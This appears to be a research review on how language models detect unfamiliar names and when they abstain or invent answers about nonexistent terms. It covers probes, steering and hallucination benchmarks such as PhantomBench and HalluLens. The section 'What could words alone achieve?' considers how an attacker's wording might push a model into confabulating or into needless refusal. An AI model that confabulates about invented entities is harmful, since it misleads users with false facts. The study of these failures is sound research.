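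Asking a model directly is a poor way to read this signal. When the researchers asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and steering changed this only a little. Predicting wrong answers is harder than detecting unfamiliar names. In a related model, the best latent for telling right answers from wrong ones reached an AUROC of 0.73. It was active on text about facts nobody has found out or disclosed, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation.

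### Familiarity by degrees

Ferrando and colleagues discarded the entities that were only partly familiar to a model. Two studies on Polish names, both from July 2026, make it possible to examine these intermediate cases because their names range from famous to obscure.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models. The questions asked in Polish about famous, obscure and invented athletes, writers, musicians and cities, with 42 of each. Brzezinka trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations at the end of each question, before the model began to answer. The probe separated famous from invented names almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99–1.00, even in the smallest model. Simple measures of how widely activity spread across the network separated famous from obscure real names nearly as well (0.96–1.00),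 so the models are not only reacting to invented names looking odd.

The models were much better at recognising names than at recalling facts about the people. All four had a clear signal that the 42 famous athletes were familiar. But an automated judge checked five answers about each athlete, and the models, from smallest to largest, got all five right for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of them. Even the largest could therefore reliably describe fewer than half.

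The second study, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), used 1,200 real entities, ranked by visits to their Polish Wikipedia pages, and 240 invented ones. The invented names split into about as many tokens as the real ones. The study covered twelve models from four families: Bielik, Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3, and PLLuM, which consists of existing models trained further on Polish text. In the largest model of each family, the probe separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.86–0.93, somewhat better than a classifier that used only the spelling (0.79).

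In the two Polish families, the probe's score also tended to rise with popularity. The rank correlation between score and popularity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order, was 0.28–0.57 in these families and at most 0.11 in Gemma 4 and Qwen3. Size alone made little difference, since the correlation rose only from 0.08 to 0.11 between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models. Further training on Polish text raised it more, from 0.10 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.19 to 0.36 in another. These results are consistent with a name becoming more familiar to a model the more often it appears in the training text.

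Brzezinka then steered Gemma-4-12B, the only one of these models that ever declined to answer. The steering direction was the average activation at layer 30 for famous athletes minus the average for obscure and invented ones.

| Athletes (42 in each group) | Share declined, no steering | Pushed towards "familiar" | Pushed towards "unfamiliar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Obscure but real | 0.81 | 0.00 | not reported |
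| Invented | 0.64 | 0.00 | not reported |

With steering, the share of obscure and invented athletes that the model declined to write about fell from 0.73 to 0.00, and the model wrote fluent biographies of people who did not exist. Without steering, the model declined to write about invented athletes somewhat less often than obscure real ones, but the groups are too small to establish a difference.

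The shares changed steadily as the push grew stronger. Pushes of the same size in random directions never made the model decline in Polish, and strong random pushes turned its output into nonsense. Brzezinka's pushes added about 13% of the activations' length in the "familiar" direction and 39% in the "unfamiliar" one, compared with roughly 200% in the earlier work by Ferrando and colleagues. But Brzezinka applied them at every position, including while the model was writing its answer.

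A model may represent familiarity and the decision to decline separately. Brzezinka built a second direction at layer 44 by comparing questions the model had declined with ones it had answered. The two directions were nearly perpendicular. Pushing the model away from refusal at layer 44 cut the share of questions it declined about obscure and invented athletes from 0.73 to 0.36, but pushing it towards refusal had no effect on questions about famous ones. This would fit with middle layers registering familiarity and later layers turning it into a decision.

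The experiment does not show that the sequence runs this way in normal use. Brzezinka calculated and tested the directions on the same athletes, and the familiarity direction may also reflect popularity or the form of a name. As Brzezinka points out, the result shows that the direction can strongly change the decision. Showing that the model's own familiarity signal feeds into the decision would require changing that signal only while the model processes the question, using new names.

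### A signal with no policy to act on it

Three of the four model families, Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3, carried the familiarity signal, but their largest models never declined to answer. Each gave 1,600 answers, 400 of them about invented names. Gemma-4-12B declined 246 of the 400 questions about invented names and 533 of the 1,200 about real ones. In Brzezinka's study of Bielik alone, an audit of 2,520 answers about athletes found two refusals and one hedged reply.

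Even in Gemma 4, familiarity only partly determined whether the model answered. It declined 52–64% of the time when asked about real people in the three professions, but only 3% of the time when asked about real cities. Brzezinka interprets this as a general caution about biographies, in addition to the familiarity signal. The model might therefore explain an invented town more readily than an invented athlete, even if both names sound equally natural.

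If a model never declines to answer, it will explain a clumsy invented term as readily as a natural-sounding one. An experiment on that model will find no effect of wording, even if wording changes the signal inside it. Testing whether wording affects the decision to answer therefore requires a model that sometimes abstains. For the same reason, a high hallucination rate does not prove that a model failed to detect that a term was unfamiliar.

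Developers can try to train the missing connection into a model. In *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues describe a method that builds the benefit of steering into the model, so nobody has to monitor and edit its activations while it runs.

### Does the model use the feature?

Steering may push a latent to values it never reaches on ordinary text, and this may trigger computations that ordinary text would not. A latent could therefore control abstention when steered but play little part in the model's usual decision. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, raise this objection and test it on the latents that Ferrando and colleagues published.

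They first confirmed the original findings. On 800 entities not used to choose the latents, the known-entity latent separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.87, and the unknown-entity latent scored 0.75. On 400 questions about unknown entities, steering with the unknown-entity latent raised abstention from 33% to 79%.

Che and Li then compared the strength of that steering with the latent's natural values. On another 400 questions about unknown entities, the latent had a median value of about 5 and never exceeded 32. The published steering raised it to about 118. They also set the latent to two values at the last token of the entity's name. At 15.5, which is high but still natural, abstention went from 37.0% to 38.5%, a change that could be due to chance. Abstention clearly increased only at 118, far outside the natural range, where it reached 49.0%.

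The known-entity latent failed a similar test based on a natural change of wording. For example, the same video game can appear in a question as "Battlefield Play4Free" or "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, using the common name instead of the rare one raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points and also raised the latent's value. When Che and Li kept the rare name and copied in only the latent's value from the common-name version, accuracy did not improve (a change of −0.2 points). Copying all the activations at that position recovered nearly the whole gain (10.6 points). The common name therefore changed something inside the model that mattered for the answer, but this latent did not carry that change.

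#### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li's main tests pair questions of the same form, one about a known entity and one about an unknown entity. Gemma 2 2B abstained on 30% of the known entities and 58% of the unknown ones, while Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 30% and 75%. The tests measure how much of this gap depends on a particular feature.

Installation copies the feature's value from the question about the unknown entity into the question about the known entity. If the feature is enough to produce abstention, the model should abstain on the known entity about as often as on the unknown one. The score is the rise in abstention divided by the natural gap, so 1 means the feature reproduces the whole gap and 0 means it reproduces none.

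Removal copies the feature's value the other way, from the known entity to the unknown one. If abstention depends on the feature, abstention should fall. The score is that decrease divided by the same gap.

Rescue starts with an edit at an earlier layer that makes an unknown entity look more familiar, which lowers both the feature's value and abstention. Che and Li leave this edit in place and restore only the feature to its original value at a later layer. The score is the share of the lost abstention that returns. A high score means the earlier edit reduced abstention mainly by changing the feature.

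They ran these tests on the two published latents and on a familiarity direction in each model, calculated as the difference between average activations for known and unknown entities. For comparison, they tested a set of 147 features that help Pythia, a small model, choose between "is" and "are".

| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
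| Known-entity latent, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Familiarity direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Familiarity direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Grammar features, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The published latents score far below the grammar features, which show what a strong result looks like. All four of the latents' scores are compatible with no effect, but the uncertainty is large. The unknown-entity latent's installation score could be anywhere from about −0.10 to 0.34, so this latent may still make a modest contribution.

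Editing the familiarity directions worked better, but which edit had the larger effect differed by model. In Llama, giving known entities the value of unknown ones raised abstention from 30% to 70%, while giving unknown entities the value of known ones lowered it only from 75% to 72%. In Gemma, the first edit raised abstention from 30% to 38%, and the second lowered it from 58% to 41%.

This may be because the models combine evidence differently. If several parts of a network produce the same warning signal and any one of them can trigger abstention, adding a signal has a large effect and removing one has little, as seen in Llama. If the model needs several signals together, adding one has little effect but removing one breaks the combination, as seen in Gemma. Che and Li also mention that later parts of a network can compensate for an edit, which would make a feature look less important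 than it is.

The low scores therefore do not show that these models ignore familiarity, because each edit changed only one feature at one token. In a separate check on a direction that controls refusals to follow instructions, removing the direction at one token lowered refusals by 6 percentage points, while removing it at every layer and position lowered them by 45. Natural values can also have large effects, since setting the same direction to its usual value for refusals raised them by 29 points. The narrower criticism is that a feature that tracks familiarity and can steer abstention may still account for little of the difference that the model shows on ordinary questions.

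### Two further audits

Che and Li cite two other studies from 2026 that also separate detecting unfamiliar names from acting on them. In one of them, *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B about real and invented places and things, with questions such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer on, a probe separated invented from real entities perfectly, yet the model made up answers about roughly 70% of the invented ones. When the researchers steered the model using the average difference in activations between the two groups, it declined to answer less often instead of more.

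They also compared two directions taken from the weights the model uses to choose its words. One makes cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" more likely and separates invented names from real ones. The other makes words of refusal such as "cannot" more likely. The angle between them was about 83 degrees, close to a right angle, and results were similar in three other models.

The angle is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the words by hand and many different directions can detect invented names equally well. They also found that the angle does not predict whether a behaviour is easy to steer. Llama 3.2 1B had nearly the same angle as Gemma but declined all the questions about invented entities, so the information must have reached its decision by some other route. The failed steering does not contradict Ferrando and colleagues, who used a different latent at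 a different layer of the same model.

Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, repeated the search for entity features in Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model trained to reason. The best latent distinguished known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.81, but steering with it had no effect on how well the model's refusals matched its knowledge. Switching off 200 latents together had a far larger effect than switching off 200 at random, but it only made the model worse. Wrong answers about known entities rose from 62% to 77%, and correct ones fell from 8% to 0%. Vicentino could use the latents to make the model confabulate, but not to limit its answers to what it knew.

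### What could words alone achieve?

Steering shows that changing a feature inside the model can change its behavior, but not that ordinary text can change the feature in the same way. Che and Li's exchanges are a better guide to the effects of ordinary text because they only give the feature values that real questions produce.

An attacker who wants a model to answer about an invented term instead of abstaining has to make something unknown look familiar, as in the removal test. In Gemma, giving unknown entities the familiarity of known ones reduced abstention by 17 percentage points when the change was made along the familiarity direction, and by 2 to 5 points when it was made to single latents. The reduction was 3 points in Llama, and 73 points in Brzezinka's steering experiment on a different model. An attacker who wants a needless refusal has to make something known look unfamiliar,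 as in the installation test. That raised abstention by 40 points in Llama but only 7 in Gemma along the familiarity direction.

Wording could have a larger effect than these figures show. A different wording changes all the activations together, and in the experiment with video games and other aliases, the full set of activations carried an effect that the single latent did not. Che and Li's "unknown" entities were real ones that the models had learned little about, so an invented term might behave differently.

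Galeone and colleagues report one result, obtained without steering, in which wording may have mattered. Their model declined 40% of questions about obviously invented names, such as the capital of "Karvistan", but only 13% of questions with more plausible inventions, such as who signed the "Treaty of Valmora". The fluency hypothesis predicts this pattern, but there were only 30 questions of each type, and they differed in subject and form as well as in how natural the names sounded. Their detection tests used obviously invented names, so they do not show whether the plausible ones registered as more familiar in the model.

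A direct test would ask the same question about pairs of invented terms that differ only in how natural they sound. It would first measure whether the natural-sounding term produces a stronger familiarity signal and fewer abstentions, then copy the signal's value from that term to the clumsy one. If the model became more likely to explain the clumsy term, that would be evidence that wording affects the model's answers through the familiarity signal. None of these studies ran that test. Most of them used models with 27 billion parameters or fewer, so the mechanism may differ in the largest current systems.

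## How often do models explain things that do not exist?

Models explain things that do not exist anywhere from almost 0% to more than 90% of the time, depending on the model, the invention and the question. The largest set of measurements comes from PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen's collection of made-up terms and names. It can also be used to test the prediction that models explain a made-up term more often when the question presupposes that the term exists.

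### How to make 62,411 things that do not exist

Jung and Gonen began with 17 collections of real terms and names, most of them from medicine, science, law and lists of events. They invented terms such as "entermolecule chemistry" by replacing half of the words in a real term. Each replacement was either a blend of two words, cut at common prefixes and suffixes, or another real word, as in "urodynamic carotid stenosis". They invented names by joining a phrase that recurs in real names, such as "Battle for", to a rarer one, such as "Wagner".

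This produced 109,573 candidates. Jung and Gonen searched for each one, in four styles of capitalisation, in Dolma, a public collection of web pages, books, research papers and code. They discarded the 31,001 candidates that appeared there at least once. They then removed some of the names that shared the same phrase, which left 36,901 terms and 25,510 names.

A term can exist without appearing in Dolma, which ends in 2023, or it may appear there in a slightly different form. Jung and Gonen therefore checked 2,260 of the invented terms again. Gemini 2.5 Flash, using web search, judged that 4.6% existed, and 6.9% had a close variant in Dolma. Excluding either group hardly changed the results.

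Two fluent English speakers also rated how well formed and how specific a sample of the inventions sounded. The invented terms scored about as well as rare real terms. The invented names sounded as well formed as rare real names but more generic, averaging 2.6 out of 5 for specificity, compared with 3.6 for the real names. A model may treat a generic name as a description, in which case its explanation isn't a claim that a particular event took place.

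For each invention, the researchers asked models whether it exists, what it means, and when and where it originated or happened. Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified each reply as an abstention or not. In a check on 120 replies, its labels agreed with those of four human annotators about as well as the annotators' labels agreed with one another.

### Asking whether it exists and asking what it means

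Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions about the whole collection. On average, they accepted an invention 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, and explained it 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. The gap was wider in Google's commercial Gemini models, which answered questions about a sample of 1,060 terms.

| Hallucination rate | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
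|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six open models, all terms and names | 16.2% | 33.4% | 22.0% | 28.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, terms | 3.3% | 33.2% | 12.5% | 16.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, terms | 6.8% | 37.0% | 7.0% | 19.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, terms | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% | 27.1% |

When asked directly, Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted that a term existed in 6.3% of cases, but it explained 41.6% of the terms. It therefore explained at least 35% of them without accepting that they existed. This resembles the finding that smaller models can detect an unfamiliar name internally and still answer. The share of terms explained rose from 33.2% in Gemini 2.5 Flash to 41.6% in the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash.

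These results fit the prediction about presupposition, but the questions differ in other ways too. A model can answer "Does X exist?" with a single word, while "What does X mean?" asks for a definition, which the model can build from the parts of the term. The results for questions about dates and places fit the prediction less well. "Where was X discovered?" presupposes X's existence at least as strongly as "What does X mean?" does, yet it drew fewer false answers. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 10.0% of the inventions when asked whether they existed, but gave a date or other details for only 1.4% when asked when they originated or happened.

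Jung and Gonen found that models invented answers more often when asked about a term's origin, uses or related concepts than when asked about dates or places. They suggest that models invent more when a question leaves more room for plausible answers. The difference may also come partly from how they classify replies. If a model replies that a term has no particular date, they count this as an abstention, even though the model has treated the term as real. The low rates for dates may therefore leave out some replies that accept the term as real.

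A cleaner test would use the same request each time and vary only whether the wording implies that the term is real. For example, it could compare "What does X mean?" with "If X is a real term, what does it mean?"

### Low rates can come from caution

Averaged over the four types of question, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest hallucination rate of the six open models, at 7.3%, and Gemma 3 12B had the highest, at 73.3%. Part of the difference comes from general caution, since the three models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common real ones.

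In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error in 13 models. They asked 5,000 short questions with answers in Wikipedia and counted how often each model refused to answer. They also asked about things that do not exist. They made up 8,000 names, such as "Penapis lusitanica", by mixing words from the real names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines. They had language models invent another 1,950 businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, and searched the web to check that the names did not exist.

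| Model | Questions about real facts answered | Recombined names accepted | Names invented by models accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 20% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 41% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 43% | 11% | 2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 67% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 66% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B | 92% | 95% | 78% |

Llama 3.1 8B accepted few inventions, but it also answered only 17% of the questions about real facts. GPT-4o answered 96% of those questions but accepted far more inventions, including two thirds of the recombined names. Combining the two tests gives a rough estimate of sensitivity, d′, although the questions differ in form. For recombined names, d′ is about 1.33 for GPT-4o, 1.03 for Llama 3.1 405B and −0.11 for Llama 3.1 8B. By this measure GPT-4o was the best of the three at telling real from invented, although it would rank last on a benchmark made up only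 of inventions.

All 13 models accepted recombined names more often than names that other models had invented. Claude 3 Haiku accepted 69% of the recombined names and 10% of the model-invented ones. The recombined names were mostly scientific and the model-invented ones mostly commercial or historical, so the difference could come from either the subject or how the names were made.

### Size, reasoning and specialist training

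Larger models are not reliably better at abstaining. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, the share of invented terms that a model explained fell from 22.8% at 1.7 billion parameters to 8.0% at 14 billion, then rose to 13.7% at 32 billion. For questions about where an invented event or other named thing was located, the rate rose from 16.1% to 43.1% between the two largest models.

Jung and Gonen also report that Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters explained 26.4% of the terms, while Llama 3.3 with 70 billion explained 50.9%. These models differ in version as well as size. Bang and colleagues tested both versions at 70 billion parameters and found that version 3.3 accepted 67% of recombined names, against 41% for version 3.1. Version 3.3 also answered questions about real facts much more often. Much of the apparent effect of size may therefore arise because version 3.3 answers more readily.

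The evidence on reasoning is also mixed. At low effort, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which reasons before it answers, accepted only 4.1% of invented terms as real but explained 54.8% of them. At medium effort it explained 41.0%. This drop may not be an improvement, because the rates count only finished replies, and at medium effort the model often used up its token limit before answering. It finished only 80% of its replies about meaning and 25% of those about place.

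Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more, but the models they compared may also differ in other ways. Gemma 3 12B, which they do not class as a reasoning model, had the highest hallucination rate in their main comparison. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison by testing models with reasoning switched on and off. GPT-5.2 abstained considerably more with reasoning on, while DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less.

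Training on a specialist subject can make a model more or less likely to accept invented terms. MedGemma 4B, a medical version of Gemma 3, explained or otherwise accepted 47% of invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model. BioMistral 7B did worse than the model it came from (76% against 67%), and so did SaulLM 7B on invented legal terms (90% against 64%). More exposure to a field could help a model recognise terms that do not belong to it, but could also make the parts of an invented term more familiar. The benchmark cannot show which effect occurred in each model.

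### Abstentions that contain false claims

A model can decline to explain something invented and still mislead the user. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions by hand and found that 23 also made specific claims about related things. In 11 of those 23 (17% of all 64), some of the claims were false. For example, Mistral 7B replied that the invented "Delta Air train crash" was not widely known, then described a Delta shuttle train colliding at Los Angeles airport on 1 November 2017. The hallucination rate misses such cases because it counts the whole reply as an abstention.

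A model asked about an invented term sometimes explains a real thing with a similar name, without mentioning the switch. For example, one reply to a question about "deathinducing excitation" described the death-inducing signaling complex, a real group of proteins. The benchmark counts such replies as hallucinations, but the explanations may be correct. The model may have misread the term or assumed it was a typing error, so these replies do not show that it mistook the invented term for one it knew.

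### Are invented terms a good substitute for rare ones?

Researchers want to know how models treat obscure real terms, but checking the answers takes expert knowledge. They can check answers about invented terms without it. Jung and Gonen tested whether invented terms could stand in for obscure real ones by comparing them with rare real concepts, which appear at most 15 times in Dolma, and common ones, which appear at least 500 times.

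They calculated abstention rates for 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept. The rates for invented concepts correlated at 0.78 with those for rare concepts, but at only 0.31 with those for common ones. A generally cautious model would abstain more on everything, so the weaker correlation with common concepts suggests that invented and rare concepts have something in common beyond the model's overall caution.

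Models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts. Jung and Gonen sorted the abstentions into five types, such as admitting uncertainty, suggesting a different term or asking for context. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions of types) to 1 (no overlap), the median distance between invented and rare concepts was 0.09, while common concepts were more than 0.4 away from both. When models abstained on a common concept, they more often accepted the concept but rejected the question as not applying to it.

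Fan and colleagues seem to contradict this. They wrote 350 short questions about invented artworks and research papers and about real but obscure ones, using the same templates for both. For example, they asked which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", an invented artwork, and what the dimensions are of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar. Models tended to abstain on the invented works and to give wrong answers about the obscure ones.

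Fan and colleagues suggest that something made up usually leaves no consistent trace in the training data, while an obscure real work leaves a few. Those traces may be enough for a model to guess, but not to answer correctly. This fits Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake about Andrej Karpathy's papers.

The two findings can both be true. A high correlation means that models that abstain more on invented terms also tend to abstain more on rare ones, but the two rates can still differ. Suppose three models abstain on 90%, 70% and 50% of invented terms, and on 60%, 40% and 20% of rare ones. The correlation is perfect, yet every model abstains less on the rare terms.

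The studies also count different things. Jung and Gonen recorded only whether a model abstained on a rare concept, so a correct explanation and a false one count the same. Fan and colleagues counted wrong answers, and they asked for details such as a paper's identification number, which few models could have memorised. They invented titles of artworks and papers, which reveal little about which gallery holds the artwork or who wrote the paper, whereas the parts of an invented medical term can suggest a whole definition.

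Invented terms are therefore a reasonable way to compare how readily models answer questions about unfamiliar things. They are less useful for estimating how often a model will be wrong about obscure things that are real, and may make the model look safer than it is.

### The kind of fact the question asks for

A model might also answer because the question makes an answer easy to produce, whether or not the name looks familiar. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, propose an explanation of this kind. They start from the finding that, for some relations, one simple formula can take a model's activations for a subject and approximate its activations for the answer:

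ô = W · s + b

Here s is the list of numbers for the subject, such as a landmark, and ô is the estimated list of numbers for the answer, such as its country. W and b are the same for every landmark. If the formula works well, the relation is close to linear. The model could then apply something like it to an invented landmark and produce a country without having stored any fact about that landmark. A relation such as "father of" fits the formula less well, so the model's answer has to depend more on stored facts about the particular person.

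To measure linearity, Lu and colleagues fitted the formula to three quarters of the real examples of each relation and tested it on the rest. Their score is the average of

cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)

where o is the true list for the answer, and the cosine, cos, is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The score shows how much closer the formula gets to the answer than the subject's own activations were. In examples from the paper, it is 0.94 for the country of a landmark and 0.62 for the chief executive of a company.

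They then asked four models about 3,000 invented subjects, 200 for each of 15 relations. When asked "What country is Tedoso Hall in?", one model answered "United States". The more linear the relation, the more often the models gave an answer instead of abstaining. The correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, and the correlation was also 0.58 for a much larger model with 123 billion parameters.

The names might explain this correlation if the more linear relations had more realistic subjects. Lu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate each name on scales such as how real, how fictional and how nonsensical it looked. The correlation was still 0.67–0.70 after controlling for each rating separately. This is evidence that the kind of fact matters in addition to the name. Natural wording could still have an effect, because the analysis compared averages for whole relations, not more and less natural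 names within the same relation.

The number of possible answers is harder to rule out as an explanation. There are few continents and constellations but many possible fathers, so a model can more easily guess a plausible continent. When Lu and colleagues controlled for how many different answers a relation effectively has, the effect of linearity weakened and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.09). They also did not change the models' activations to test whether linearity causes the answers.

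Lu and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Jung and Gonen's suggestion that models invent more when the question allows a wider range of answers. Countries and constellations form short lists, yet questions about them drew many false answers. This is possibly because Lu and colleagues told the models to answer with a single short phrase, which favours facts that fit into a word or two. When models can write freely, a vague definition may be easier to produce than a date. Experiments on natural-sounding names therefore need to keep the question the same, or researchers may mistake the effect of the question for that of the name.

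### The same model can have very different rates

Rates are available for three benchmarks of invented terms and names, and three small models appear in all of them. The table shows how much these models' results depend on the benchmark.

| Share of inventions accepted or answered | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and Gonen, questions about meaning | 14% | 51% | 11% |
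| Bang and colleagues, recombined names | 20% | 95% | 64% |
| Bang and colleagues, names invented by models | 7% | 78% | 34% |
| Lu and colleagues, told to answer in a short phrase | 21% | 48% | 87% |
| Lu and colleagues, no added instruction | 0.1% | 27% | 27% |
| Lu and colleagues, told to answer only if they know | 0.03% | 4% | 0% |

Lu and colleagues used the same invented subjects in all their rows, so changing the instruction alone moved Qwen 2.5 7B from 87% to 27% and then to zero. A request for a short phrase leaves little room to express doubt, and a model may treat it as a demand for an answer. Instructions can move the gate's threshold a long way without changing how familiar an invented name looks.

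The rows from different benchmarks are harder to compare because the inventions, questions and judges all differ. Bang and colleagues often stated what kind of thing the invented term named, as in "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica." Jung and Gonen put the term in quotation marks and often asked only what it meant. Telling a model that a name belongs to an animal may make it more likely to describe the animal, although neither team tested this directly.

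The models' ranking changes too. Of the three models, Qwen 2.5 7B abstained most often on Jung and Gonen's questions about meaning and least often when Lu and colleagues asked for a short phrase. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from a single hallucination rate unless they also know the instruction and the form of the question.

### The newest models

Independent tests suggest that the best current models are much better at declining to answer questions about real facts they do not know. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Google's then unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 4.2% in November 2026 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions by the company Artificial Analysis. This was the lowest rate of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

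Developers also report progress. Anthropic describes hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the company's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that model had the best results of any Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty. The measures included resistance to false premises, which is close to what a model needs when asked about an invented term.

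Given these results, the newest models probably explain fewer invented terms than the small models in the table, but the results don't show how often they do so. The closest figures come from Wang and Song's test, in which three recent models claimed to recognise 5–20% of synthetic names. Those models had to say whether they recognised a name, which is closer to asking whether a term exists than to asking what it means. The results for Gemini 3.6 Flash suggest that a model may explain invented terms more often than it claims to recognise them.

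## Does a natural-sounding invention fool a model more than a clumsy one?

A natural-sounding invention probably fools a model more than a clumsy one, but the only large measurement shows a small effect. In PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen's collection of made-up terms and names, models accepted or explained the more natural inventions slightly more often. This is a correlation, and an experiment with made-up Italian words found that models mostly ignore letter patterns that guide people. The kind of invention seems to matter more than how natural it sounds. Models are fooled more often by new combinations of real words than by new single words or misspelled names.

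### How to make up a natural-sounding word

Every language has patterns, called phonotactics, that determine which sounds can occur together. For example, "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not, because English words can't begin with "bn". Spelling has similar patterns. Pseudowords such as "hension" follow them but mean nothing, and people mistake these for familiar words more often than they do clumsy strings such as "stofwus".

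Psychologists often make pseudowords with a program called Wuggy. According to *Words that make SENSE* (2026), it preserves the internal structure of real words' syllables and how often one part follows another. In *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2025) used Wuggy to turn "sending" into "monding", which has the same length and a similar syllable pattern.

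*Around the world in 60 words* (van Rijn, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used another method, building words from letter statistics for vocabulary tests in eight languages. The researchers counted every run of five letters in each language's nouns. A program then picked a run that can begin a word, kept adding runs that start with the last four letters of the previous one, and stopped when it reached a run that can end a word. One result was "washioneer", which the program could have built from "washing", "fashion", "parishioner" and "pioneer", since each shares four letters in a row with the next where they join. The researchers removed real words and likely compounds, then chose pseudowords whose letter sequences were about as rare as those of the real words in the test.

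They also tested whether GPT-3, a model from 2020, could tell real words from fake ones. It classified 98% of the English items correctly, compared with 86% for native speakers in the United Kingdom. Natural spelling therefore rarely led even an old model to accept individual invented English words as real. But the test covered only whether a word exists, and models are usually better at judging that than at declining to explain a made-up term.

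### How a model reads an invented word

A reader can get a hint of a word's meaning from any group of letters in it, but most language models receive only tokens, which can split those groups. *Pseudowords as probes* gives examples from GPT-4o. Many English words for things that shine begin with "gl". The model receives "glitter" as "gl" and "itter", which keeps this hint, but "glisten" as "g" and "listen", which loses it. The same happens with pseudowords. The invented Italian word "mesetta" becomes "mes" and "etta", a real ending that means "small", while "silargloipe" becomes "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", none of which suggests a meaning to an Italian reader.

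Bunzeck and Zarrieß measured how well small research models distinguish words from pseudowords. They made pairs such as "sending" and "monding" and checked which one each model gave a higher probability after a blank space. With common words, models that process individual letters gave the real word a higher probability in 97–99% of pairs. Most models that process tokens did so in 67–88%, and one did worse than chance. With an ordinary sentence before the word, nearly all the models passed 90%. A token-based model can therefore give an isolated invention a higher probability than a common real word, so log-probability is only a rough measure of how natural a single word looks to a person.

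A model's activations may contain more information than these probabilities. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes nonwords made by shuffling the tokens of real words while keeping tokens such as "ing" in their usual position. A probe distinguished real words from these nonwords with up to 89% accuracy. It may have detected common token sequences instead of whole words, a possibility noted in the paper. If so, the probe measured something close to fluency.

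In *Signal in Noise* (2022), Chu, Srinivasa Desikan and colleagues compared natural and clumsy inventions using CharacterBERT, a model that turns the letters of each word into a list of numbers. They gave it 40,000 English words, 20,000 pseudowords and 40,000 random strings of letters, and placed the results on a scale from 0 to 1. The median was 0.75 for real words, 0.50 for pseudowords and 0.17 for random strings. They also trained a classifier that separated real words from random strings with 98.9% accuracy. When it sorted the pseudowords into the same two groups, it put 64% with the real words.

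Natural inventions looked more like real words than clumsy ones did, as the fluency hypothesis predicts. But CharacterBERT does not answer questions, so the experiment cannot show that this resemblance would lead a model to claim knowledge. Current chat models also mostly read tokens, which may hide some of the patterns CharacterBERT could use.

### Small correlations in PhantomBench

Jung and Gonen looked for features that make an invention more likely to fool a model. They asked seven open models the four basic questions about each invention's existence, meaning, date and place, and counted how many of the 28 replies accepted or explained it. They then calculated rank correlations between the resulting hallucination rate and five features.

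| Feature of the invention | Correlation with hallucination rate | Models with the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 0.19 | 7 of 7 |
| Largest surprise at a boundary between words | −0.20 | 7 of 7 |
| Similarity to the real term it came from | 0.21 | 7 of 7 |
| Similarity between its words, measured with fastText | 0.11 | 6 of 7 |
| Similarity between its words, measured with e5 | −0.03 | 4 of 7 |

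Surprise at a boundary measures how improbable a word is after the one before it, so a high value means the words fit together badly. FastText and e5 are programs that represent text as lists of numbers, which can be used to calculate how similar two words are.

The first three correlations have the sign expected under the fluency hypothesis in every model, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But they are small. A correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation in how the inventions rank. Ignoring ties and assuming a bell-shaped distribution, the invention with the higher log-probability in a random pair would also have the higher hallucination rate roughly 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. An attacker who chose between two PhantomBench terms by log-probability alone would gain little.

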